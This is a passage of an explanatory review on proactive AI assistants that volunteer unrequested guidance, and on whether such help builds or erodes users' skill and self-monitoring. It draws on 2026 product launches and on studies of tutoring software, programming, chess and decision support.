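# Proactive AI assistants and unsolicited guidance: effects on reliance, skill and independent reasoning

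## What a proactive assistant is and what it could change

A proactive assistant is an AI system that observes a person's ongoing work and can send messages or act without being asked. The work may be a document on a screen, code in an editor or a calculation on paper in front of a camera, and the messages range from a simple warning to a finished correction. With most other software help, the person has to stop and ask a question. Large technology companies released general proactive assistants to the public in 2026, but it is still unclear whether unrequested help makes people better at their work or only improves the results while they have it. Few studies have followed users of such an assistant over time, so much of the evidence comes from tutoring software, programming tools, chess and decision support (systems that recommend a choice to a person who makes the final decision).

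### One wrong formula

Suppose the treasurer of a small club keeps its accounts in a spreadsheet. Income for January to December is in cells B2 to B13, and in B14 she types =SUM(B2:B12), which leaves out December. The total looks plausible, so she starts drawing a chart. An assistant that monitors her screen has enough information to detect the error, and it could respond in several ways.

| Response | Definition | In the example | Left for the treasurer |
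|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A message that something here deserves attention, with no word on what to do | "Check cell B14." | Finding the fault and correcting it |
| Hint | A message that points towards the next step but leaves the step to the user | "Does the range in B14 cover every month?" | Comparing the range with the rows and correcting it |
| Solution reveal | A message that gives the answer or the next step outright | "B14 should be =SUM(B2:B13)." | Judging whether the answer is right, and typing it |
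| Direct action | The assistant changes the work itself | The formula and the total change | Noticing the change |

These messages are unsolicited, or volunteered, guidance if the treasurer did not ask for them. On-demand (reactive) help comes only when the user requests it. She could get the same hint on demand by selecting B14 and asking why the total looks low, but she would first have to suspect the total, and in the example she does not. Education researchers call it help avoidance when people need help and do not ask for it, and help abuse when they ask without needing it. Volunteered guidance reaches people who need help but do not ask, but it also means the treasurer does not have to notice for herself that her total might be wrong, which is a skill in itself.

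An assistant can also offer help and wait for the user to accept. With automatic delivery, it gives the help or acts without waiting. Some messages combine the two. "There is an error on this sheet, shall I show you?" offers a solution, but it also alerts the treasurer to the error, even if the treasurer declines the offer. "Would you like me to check this sheet?" offers help without revealing whether there is an error.

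An assistant's intervention policy is the rule that determines whether it waits, speaks or acts. One policy might be to wait until the treasurer leaves the sheet, then alert her, and show the solution only after she has tried and failed to fix the problem. Under any such policy, silence also becomes informative. After a dozen correct alerts, a treasurer may take the absence of another as a sign that her sheet is fine. Reliance therefore means letting the assistant's advice or silence replace one's own judgement. This is often sensible, but it becomes over-reliance when the person's own judgement would have been better, or when relying on the assistant makes them lose a skill they want to keep. A volunteer treasurer may not care about getting good at spreadsheet ranges, but an accounting student presumably does.

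### Assisted performance, unaided performance and self-monitoring

Discussions of AI help often fail to distinguish three outcomes, even though one can improve while another gets worse. Assisted performance is how well a person does with the AI available. Unaided performance, the usual measure of skill, is how well the same person does without it. Self-monitoring is checking one's own work and judging one's own understanding while working.

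Assisted performance can rise while unaided performance falls. In a hypothetical example, a trainee bookkeeper checks sheets containing 100 planted errors and finds 60 on her own. She then gets an assistant that flags 80% of the errors she misses, and she corrects everything it flags, so her score rises to 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92. Over three months she comes to check less carefully and finds only 50 errors herself, ten fewer than when she started, but with the assistant she still scores 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90.

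In general, if *p* is the share of errors a person finds alone and *a* is the share of the remainder that the assistant catches, assisted performance is *p* + *a*(1 − *p*). A loss of ten percentage points in *p* therefore lowers the assisted score by only 10 × (1 − *a*) points. That is two points here, and would be half a point if the assistant caught 95% of what the trainee misses. The better the assistant, the less the assisted score depends on the person's skill. An employer who looks only at finished sheets would see an improvement from 60 to 90 and no sign of the decline in the trainee's own skill.

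Even a before-and-after test would miss a further loss, which is the learning that the trainee would have done without AI. Suppose a colleague with no AI improves from 60 to 65 through three months of ordinary practice. The trainee is then 15 errors behind her colleague, and five of those come from this missed learning.

The formula does not determine whether *p* rises or falls, and either is plausible. Looking for an error in a spreadsheet can be productive struggle, meaning effortful work on a problem that is hard but within the learner's reach, and revealing the solution cuts that work short. But a trainee who never discovers that her ranges stop a row early will get no practice at fixing them, and a single alert might teach her to check them for the rest of her career. Researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of balancing the benefits of giving help against those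 of withholding it.

Self-monitoring needs its own measure because a person can still know how to correct errors after losing the habit of checking for them. If an examiner tells the trainee that cell B14 is wrong and she corrects it at once, she knows how ranges work. If the examiner gives her the same sheet without comment and she approves it, she has missed the error despite knowing how to fix it. A researcher can also ask her how many errors she thinks she has missed. If she guesses ten when the true figure is 50, her estimate of her own ability has moved towards her score with the assistant.

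### From Clippy to the assistants of 2026

The best-known early proactive assistant, the Office Assistant, shipped with Microsoft Office 97. It was an animated character, by default a paperclip that the public called Clippy. It drew on Lumière, a Microsoft research project on estimating what users need and weighing the expected value of interrupting them. If a user typed an address followed by "Dear", the paperclip appeared with a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter and an offer of help. Microsoft turned the feature off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

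Users disliked Clippy mainly because it interrupted them with advice that did not fit what they were doing, although complete beginners got some use out of it. The software designer Alan Cooper blamed its face instead. In his account, Microsoft misread Stanford research showing that people already respond to computers socially, and the character it added intruded on that interaction. The difference matters for later products because removing a face is far easier than making a program understand a half-written letter. Clippy waited for users to accept its offers before helping, and people resented it anyway, so asking permission does not by itself make an interruption welcome. Its advice also concerned how to operate Office, such as wizards, help pages and shortcuts, so it would not have found the missing December.

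Language models made it possible for assistants to advise people on the content of their work. An early OpenAI feature called Pulse connected to email and calendar. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo presented it as help for moments when people do not think to ask or do not know how. The assistants that followed in 2026 observe and do more.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". According to the full press release, reprinted by WebWire as *Introducing Muse*, users choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, such as whether it can only read their email or also send it. Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud and uses information from those connected services and from what the user has told it. Meta doesn't mention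 Muse continuously viewing the user's screen. Meta says Muse will make suggestions "unprompted", such as a menu for a dinner party or a grocery list from a recipe video the user saved on Instagram. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". They appear as fuzzy, colourful characters, which may test Cooper's objection again. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that a dot can monitor ongoing work across connected apps and suggest or complete the next step, and that it asks for approval before sensitive actions. When OpenAI extended dots to more subscribers on 2 December, its examples in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* included catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event,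 and preparing a refund request that is sent once the user approves. OpenAI wants dots to do more than offer guidance. Its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says a dot's real value lies in the moment when it delivers finished work before the user has thought of asking.

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), the app monitors the user's connected apps, sends a short brief each morning, and otherwise messages them only when something needs attention. The sample brief on Anthropic's *Claude Duet* product page alerts a café owner that two slides of an investor presentation need her review. It also reports that refunds for 27 wrong orders are already drafted, an example of automatic delivery of work she has not requested that morning, and that a $640 permit fee awaits her approval. Duet also takes over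 part of her self-monitoring, because Anthropic designed it to decide what needs her attention and what can wait.

All three products volunteer guidance as well as carry out tasks. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) thinks this guidance will make them succeed, because people often cannot think what to ask a system that can do almost anything. He also expects users to switch off an assistant that nudges them too often, though he found that Muse and Dots struck a fair balance in his early testing. He is one enthusiast describing convenience, and he does not address the effects on users' skill.

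The approvals that the companies describe cover actions with consequences in the world, such as payments and outgoing email, so they do not address skill either. An assistant needs no approval to reveal a solution, and once the treasurer has read "B14 should be =SUM(B2:B13)", she can no longer find the error herself.

Most of the advertised examples are errands, such as chasing refunds, and few people mind losing practice at those. The treasurer's case is closer to what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described in August 2026. In an interview reported by the news agency IANS and published by Prokerala as *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026), he imagined a ChatGPT that continuously monitors the user's screen, meetings and calls. As the user types a sales pitch or a strategy document, it could suggest improvements, flag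 a possible mistake or offer to take over a task. Altman said that users would control its access and that it would not make decisions for them. According to IANS, he said such a version could appear within six months, while Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says ChatGPT Could Track Computer Activity, Meetings Within Six Months* describes a "genuinely useful version" arriving in that time.

Part of the technology already exists. OpenAI's Computer History, an opt-in feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac, logs clicks, typing and switches between apps, and can suggest automations for the user's habits, as Prokerala also reports. Suggesting that a user automate a monthly report still falls short of commenting on a formula they typed ten seconds ago.

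### What a decisive experiment would need

Researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without such an assistant to measure its effect on their skill. If they compared people who chose to switch it on with those who did not, they could not separate the assistant's effect from the reasons for that choice. Weaker spreadsheet users might switch it on because they want more help, or keener users might do so because they tend to try new software first.

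The experiment would need at least three groups doing the same work. One gets the proactive assistant, another gets the same model with the same view of the screen but has to ask for help, and a third works with no AI. Comparing the proactive group with the no-AI group measures the assistant's total effect, but any AI help might have had the same result. To test whether unprompted help matters, the researcher has to compare the proactive group with the group that has to ask. People who have to ask will probably receive less help, so a difference between these two groups could come from the amount of help rather than from who started the exchange. A fourth group could control for this if each member received as many messages as a matched person in the asking group requested, of the same kinds, but at moments the system picks.

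Everyone would take a test without AI before the experiment and another some weeks after it begins, with a gap between their last use of the assistant and the final test. The final test should use new sheets with familiar kinds of error. Nobody should tell participants where to look, because the test would not measure self-monitoring if they did. During the assisted period, the researcher could let some errors pass without an alert and send a few false alerts. Those trials would show whether people have begun to assume that no alert means no error and that the assistant's advice is correct.

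Such a study would have to be fairly large. If unaided scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each group needs about 140 people who complete the final test for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. The no-AI group would also have to work where the researcher can block chatbots, which may be harder to arrange for several weeks than recruiting participants.

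## When AI help replaces practice

The argument that help erodes skill has three premises:

1. People build a skill through effortful attempts, including failed ones.
2. Help can remove the attempt, since a person who has the answer no longer needs to work it out.
3. People do not make up the lost practice elsewhere.

If all three are true, someone who gets a lot of help will end up less skilled than they would otherwise have been, even if all the help was correct. In most experiments on the argument, people had a chatbot or a help button and chose when to ask, so the results do not transfer directly to an assistant that offers help unasked. These experiments covered arithmetic, reading, logic puzzles, programming and writing, and the three most relevant to the argument each took participants about an hour or less.

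### Performing and learning

The psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguish performance (what a person can do during practice) from learning (the change that lasts after a delay and in new conditions). Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that either can improve without the other. Conditions that make practice feel harder often produce more durable learning, and Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call such conditions "desirable difficulties". A student who tries to recall a formula before looking it up works more slowly than one who copies it, but is more likely to remember it the following week.

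Cognitive offloading means using a tool or an action to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list. It isn't harmful in itself. According to Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, its effect on skill depends on whether the person hands over the part of the task they are meant to practise. The club treasurer loses nothing by letting a spreadsheet add up twelve numbers, but an accounting student who lets an assistant choose the range of cells loses practice at choosing ranges, even if the assistant always chooses correctly.

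### After the help is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how people perform after AI help is removed, three online randomized trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through fraction problems, and half of them had a chatbot in a sidebar. The researchers had loaded each problem and its solution into the chatbot, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. After 12 problems, they removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and there was no penalty for mistakes, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

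| Trial | Problems with AI available | Solved alone afterwards (AI group / control) | Skipped afterwards (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 12 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, 667 people | 11 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension, 201 people | 5 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left the control group with fewer weak solvers. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in that trial was small enough to be chance,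 though it was clearer in the reading trial.

Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Adults who learned fractions at school are unlikely to forget how to do them in that time. A more plausible explanation is that the control group had just warmed up on a dozen problems and the AI group had not. One of the three test problems also exactly repeated a practice problem, so some people in the control group may have remembered solving it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

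Results differ among studies with longer exposure. Fan describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, in which an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions did not detectably lower exam scores. In a university course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that 75 students with early access to an AI system got slightly higher homework marks than 78 who had to wait, and did about as well on a midterm without AI (70.0 against 71.5). Their head start covered only two homework assignments, so the study could easily have missed a small loss.

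### Different ways of using the same help

In the second fractions trial, 61% of the participants with AI access said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used the chatbot. On the unaided problems, the answer-seekers solved 65%, the hint-seekers 76% and the non-users 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. The non-users had no more help than the control group but scored 12 points higher, so that difference must come mostly from what kind of people they were. The same could be true of the 11-point gap between hint-seekers and answer-seekers, so the gap is not clear evidence that asking for hints protects skill. However, all the groups had scored about equally on the short test at the start.

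*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) raises the same problem in programming. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, but the paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

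The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors is how they learned, which fits the premise that people build skill by trying and failing. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of AI use.

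| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% |

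The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly level with the programmers who had no AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so typing alone did not seem to help. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who were already following Trio may have been more inclined to ask conceptual questions. Each row has only two to seven people, so the score for any single pattern could change a lot if the study were repeated.

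In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to control how much help people used by deducting points for it. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again for about eight. Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle phase, 42 people had no AI, while the others could press a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Of those with the button, 43 lost 0.1 points per press and 39 lost 0.18.

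This random assignment produced weak results. People with cheap help pressed the button 6.7 times on average, against 3.3 for those with expensive help. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The erosion argument predicts this order, but the difference between cheap help and no AI reached only a one-sided *p* below 0.10, which would be about 0.2 on the usual two-sided test. The difference in button presses also reached only a one-sided *p* below 0.10. Final accuracy did not differ between the groups. The cheap-help group took longer over each puzzle, at 112 seconds against 92 without AI, but the expensive-help group took only 87, so having help available did not in itself slow people down.

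Wu and colleagues calculated each person's "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that the person worked before asking for help. Someone who works for 90 seconds, asks for help and finishes 30 seconds later has a solo share of 75% on that puzzle, and someone who never asks has 100%. After the researchers accounted for initial ability, people with a higher solo share improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This suggests that five requests after a serious attempt may do less harm than one request at the start. However, the correlation is fragile, because the 95% interval for the effect ran from 0.002 to 0.246, barely excluding zero, and 75 of the 124 people never asked for help and so all had the same solo share. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are struggling to learn the puzzle may ask for help earlier.

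As Fan points out, researchers can randomly assign an interface but not the thinking a person does while using it. They can get closer by randomly assigning something that changes how people use help, as Maier and colleagues did with 704 people practising fractions. Their assistant gave general guidance by default and full answers only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw unsolicited feedback on how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skill. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50%. Participants were randomly assigned to see the feedback, but it might have worked partly by making them try harder in the test. Giving people more points for using less help changed neither outcome.

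### Where the saved time goes

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning to solve word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college and 31% in high school. Fifth-graders, who presumably had less access to chatbots, showed no change. Response times in supervised college placement tests also didn't change, so students had not simply become faster at word problems.

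College students also remembered less. On supervised questions about material they should have retained, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The data do not show which students used AI, and the fall in the odds could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. Still, if students had spent the saved time practising in other ways, their retention should not have fallen.

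Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite when students had less reason to hurry. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the control group's 50.0%. Both groups studied for about the same time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The few who had AI do the writing for them had an advantage in essay quality, but it had disappeared a week later.

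Participants in that experiment had to stay for 50 minutes, so finishing early gained them little, whereas a student using ALEKS at home can stop as soon as the work is done. Whether people make up lost practice therefore seems to depend on what they can do with the time they save. An employee who finishes a task sooner with an assistant's help will often just get another. The test in the experiment also covered facts and concepts, which people can learn by reading, but reading is a poorer substitute for practice at solving equations.

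### Learning from a finished answer

The premise that skill requires effortful attempts also has exceptions. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who used AI improved more, although they spent less time, typed less and reported less effort. They were tested a day later, so the improvement outlasted the practice session. In a second experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, which they could not edit, did as well as those who used the tool, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example.

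Copying answers may have taught Liu's participants so little partly because the answer to a fraction problem, unlike a finished cover letter, doesn't show how the problem was solved. By this reasoning, a treasurer who reads "B14 should be =SUM(B2:B13)" next to her own formula could learn something by comparing the two, but she probably won't if she clicks to accept the correction and carries on with her chart.

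Attempting a task before getting AI help does not guarantee learning either. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines and their photographs were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. After each judgement, a chatbot opened a conversation and, if the person was wrong, presented evidence to change their mind. Accuracy on those items rose by 21 percentage points, but people did not become better at judging news alone. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before any contact with the chatbot, was 6.8 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, a difference that could be chance. Over the same period, their accuracy on new items straight after the conversations fell by 15.3 points, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

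The study had no group without AI, so boredom or fatigue could account for the decline. The lack of improvement is harder to dismiss, because participants had made a dozen judgements and received detailed feedback on each. They had practised guessing, while the chatbot searched for sources and checked them. One participant recalled being "fairly passive in this process". Improvement may depend on whether people attempt the part of the task they need to learn, which here was investigating photographs rather than judging them quickly.

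### From requested help to volunteered help

In the three main experiments, by Liu, by Wu and by Shen and Tamkin, people got help with a problem only if they asked for it. The closest to a proactive assistant was the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' trials, which greeted people with an offer of help at every problem. The mechanism should still apply to unsolicited help, because reading a solution ends a person's own attempt whether or not they asked to see it.

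When help is automatic, the effect may differ in size, and there are reasons to expect a greater loss. People often decline help when they can choose. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, 33 of the 82 people with access to the button never pressed it, but automatic delivery would have given them the answers anyway. The assistant would also determine how long people work alone. If it reveals a position ten seconds into a two-minute puzzle, the person has worked alone for 8% of the time, even if they wanted to try for longer. Asking for help can also be useful work. Shen and Tamkin saw programmers reread the instructions and rewrite their questions, in one case for as long as six minutes. They expect greater losses from tools such as autocomplete, which don't require users to write a question, but they did not test this.

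There are also reasons to prefer volunteered help. When people can ask for anything, many ask for the answer, as 61% did in the second fractions trial. An assistant can be designed to volunteer only hints, and only after the person has made an attempt, so that they can't request the answer. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in a three-month experiment, chess students who received only automatic help improved by 64%, while those who could get help on demand improved by 30%.

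None of the three main experiments tested whether people can notice a problem themselves. The fractions and puzzles appeared on the screen as problems to solve, and Python reports many errors automatically. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video without being asked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced such a system and in 22.4% afterwards. The paper warns that other changes over the same period could explain the fall.

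Unsolicited alerts could help or hinder the trainee bookkeeper in learning to notice errors. She finds 60 of 100 errors on her own. Suppose an assistant flags 80% of all errors before she has looked. It takes away 48 chances to find an error herself, but it also shows her 32 errors she would have missed. If the alerts teach her what to look for, seeing those 32 could help her more than losing the 48 chances hurts her. A help button would have left her all 60 errors to find, but she would still have missed the other 40 because she would not have thought to ask about them.

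## Why people often fail to ask for help

The case for unsolicited help starts from the knowledge a person needs in order to ask for help. They have to notice that something is wrong, realise they can't fix it alone, and describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. The treasurer never suspected that her total was wrong, and someone with a better understanding of ranges would have been more likely to notice. If that holds generally, a help button is least useful to the people who most need help. The evidence comes mainly from tutoring software for mathematics and logic, which records the steps students take and the hints they request.

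### Asking too late and asking too much

Some of the best-known early evidence comes from a high-school geometry tutor that gave hints on request, ranging from general to very specific. In 2000, Aleven and Koedinger reported that students waited a long time before requesting a hint, which is help avoidance if they needed one sooner. When students did ask, they tended to pay attention only to the most specific hints, which is help abuse if a general one would have been enough. Razzaq and Heffernan report in *Hints* that a later analysis by Aleven's group classed 72% of students' actions as unproductive help-seeking. That figure depends on the researchers' model of when a student should ask, and it includes both asking too much and asking too little.

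University students also tend not to use help buttons. Students in a logic course at North Carolina State University often had difficulty with their proofs, but *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (Cody, Maniktala and colleagues, 2021) reports that they requested a median of zero hints per problem.

Some people know they need help but still don't ask for it. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (Maniktala, Cody and colleagues, 2020) cites research on novice programmers, some of whom doubted that the software's help would be useful or wanted to work independently. An unsolicited hint might help those who doubted its usefulness, but it would interrupt productive struggle for those who had chosen to work alone.

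Weaker students sometimes ask for more help than their peers. Among the eighth-graders whom Razzaq and Heffernan studied, those with lower mathematics scores requested 11 hints on average, while the others requested 5.4. The weaker students may still have asked for less help than they needed. The number of requests can't show this unless someone also judges, for each step, whether the student needed help.

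### The assistance dilemma

Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. Help can save a student time and frustration, but it can also leave them with a shallow grasp of the material or less motivation to work things out. Withholding help can avoid those problems, but the student may take longer and get frustrated. In a passage reproduced on LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* page, they place the problem at the centre of the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. They don't expect either side to win, and propose measuring how the best amount of help changes with the lesson's goal and what the student already knows.

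*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments on how the amount of help affects learning. Students using a chemistry tutor learned more from a moderate amount of help than from either fully worked examples or no help. Students using a programming tutor that volunteered hints after mistakes learned most when each hint gave just enough information for a predicted 50% chance of success. Maniktala and colleagues wanted a similar rule for problems with many correct solutions, where a tutor can't simply compare the student's work with a model answer.

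### Hints that students could hardly miss

Deep Thought, the tutor in the North Carolina logic course, has students build a proof by applying rules to the statements they start with. For example, they can derive "A implies E" from "A implies C" and "C implies E". A hint names a useful statement to derive next, and the student has to work out which rule and which earlier statements produce it.

Unsolicited hints don't help students who ignore them, so Maniktala and colleagues first studied how to present hints. In autumn 2018, they randomly assigned students to one of two designs and analysed the records of 100 of them. One design showed a text message below the work area after a minute of inactivity. The other placed the suggested statement inside the student's own proof, formatted like the student's statements but with a question mark and the label "subgoal". Students derived 93% of the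 statements suggested inside the proof and 63% of those suggested in messages.

Some of that difference may have arisen because students thought they had to follow the hints. The researchers deliberately made the hints inside the proof look like a required part of the exercise, and students deleted only two of them in the whole study, apparently because they didn't know they could. The timing also differed, since these hints appeared at random after about 40% of steps, whether or not the student had stalled.

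On a later test without hints, students who had started out weak finished in 36 minutes if their training hints had appeared inside the proof and 53 minutes if the hints had come as messages. The first group's proofs were also shorter, at 13.3 steps against 15.1. Only 41 students were in this weaker half, and stronger students showed no clear benefit. Both groups received unsolicited hints, so the experiment did not test whether such hints are better than none. Cody and colleagues later compared these hints with ones that pointed two or three steps ahead, and most students did better on the final test after training with the nearer hints.

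### Predicting an unproductive step

Maniktala and colleagues next tried to send hints only when students needed them. They first defined an unproductive step by how long it took and whether it led towards a short proof. A step is slow if it takes longer than 75% of earlier students' steps on the same problem, which was about three minutes on one easy problem and five and a half on a difficult one.

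To judge direction, they used the records of 796 earlier students. Each stage of a partly finished proof is a state *s*, and its quality *Q* depends on where earlier students went from there:

*Q*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*) *Q*(*s′*)

Here *P*(*s′* | *s*) is the share of students who moved from *s* to *s′*, and the sum runs over all the states they moved to. *R* is a reward of 100 for finishing with the shortest known proof and 80 for one of median length, with a small deduction for every step and a larger one for errors. The discount factor *γ* gives less weight to later rewards. A state therefore has high quality if students who reached it usually finished with a short proof.

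A step is efficient if it leaves the student in a state at least as good as the one where the problem began. If the starting state has a quality of 74, a step from 81 to 87 is efficient, and so is a step back from 87 to 80, because 80 is still above 74. Of the four definitions the researchers tried, this one had the strongest correlation with how short earlier students' proofs were on the final test, though the correlation was modest (−0.36).

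| Type of step | Speed and direction | Needs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-like | Quick and efficient | No |
| Strategic | Slow but efficient | No |
| Opportunistic | A single quick, inefficient step | No |
| Far off | The second or a later step in a run of quick, inefficient ones | Yes |
| Futile | Slow and inefficient | Yes |

The researchers left single quick detours alone because guessing and then checking the guess can be a good way to learn.

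These labels describe a step the student has already taken, which is too late for a hint. The group therefore trained a program, the HelpNeed predictor, to estimate at the start of each step whether the step would be far off or futile. If so, a hint appears in the proof. When the student's partial proof matches one in the records, the predictor relies mainly on the quality scores. Otherwise it uses signs such as the time spent on the problem and the number of wrongly applied rules, and its predictions are then only moderately better than chance.

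Maniktala and colleagues tuned the predictor to miss as few struggling students as possible, even if that meant false alarms. When they applied it to the records of a control group that got no unsolicited hints, it flagged 2,018 steps that students had taken without any hint, and 761 of these (38%) turned out fine. At that rate, more than a third of the hints would go to students who could have managed without them.

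### Later proofs without hints

In autumn 2019, 123 students used Deep Thought for homework, and 111 finished it. All could request hints during 15 training problems, and a randomly chosen group also received unsolicited hints whenever the predictor flagged a step. Everyone then solved five harder problems without hints, although the software still pointed out wrongly applied rules.

The group that received unsolicited hints finished the final problems in 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 minutes for the control group. Their proofs were also closer to the shortest possible, scoring 0.71 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 is best. The time difference is too large to attribute to chance. The evidence for better proofs is weaker, because the reported *p* of 0.04 fits only a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 on the usual two-sided test.

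The students with unsolicited hints also got far more help, 34 hints on average against 14, so the benefit could have come from the amount of help. The researchers argue against this because in earlier semesters, when the tutor gave unsolicited hints at random, students who received more of them took longer on the final test. But students who take more steps also receive more random hints, so the correlation may partly reflect weaker students being slower, even though the researchers adjusted for pretest scores.

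The experiment also exposed a flaw in the predictor. A student who follows a hint makes an efficient step, which looks like expertise, so the model predicts that the next step will go well too. It missed unproductive steps more than twice as often in the group with unsolicited hints (12.5% of all steps, against 5.6% in the control group). Maniktala, Chi and Barnes (2022), in *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance*, corrected this by giving students half the usual credit for progress made with a hint. For example, a step from 81 to 87 would count as reaching only 84.

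They tested the new version in spring 2020 and analysed results from 73 students. Those who received unsolicited hints completed the training in 64 minutes, compared with 90 for the control group. On the final test they took 31 minutes and the control group took 30, so the large time saving of 2019 had disappeared. Their proofs were shorter, with 39 steps in total against 44 (*p* = 0.06), and they applied rules slightly more accurately. The first COVID-19 lockdown interrupted the assignment, and the researchers now counted up to five minutes of any pause as working time, instead of one. The interruption or the new counting rule could have hidden a difference in speed. The two experiments suggest that well-timed hints lead to slightly shorter proofs later on, but only the 2019 experiment found that students also became faster.

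This work predates today's AI assistants, and researchers have since begun testing language-model tutors that offer help without being asked. Deep Thought also had hundreds of earlier attempts at the same problems and an agreed measure of a good solution, which a general assistant lacks when helping with something like a half-written strategy document.

### Human tutors who start the conversation

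*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, May 2026) examined the same question with human tutors. The study followed 635 students aged roughly 10 to 14 at one American school. In the autumn, the students practised mathematics with adaptive software alone. In the spring, university students joined as tutors by video twice a week. Students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test got proactive tutoring, in which a tutor checked on them without being asked. Students at or above the median got reactive tutoring, in which they had to ask for help by sending a message or raising a hand.

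One group was weaker from the start, so comparing the two directly would be unfair. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students who scored just below the median with those who scored just above it. These students are much alike, so a sudden jump in progress at the cutoff probably comes from the tutoring. The researchers also compared the spring with the autumn to allow for any jump that existed before the tutors arrived.

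The analysis near the cutoff covered 287 students and measured their growth on a standardised test against the national norm for their grade.

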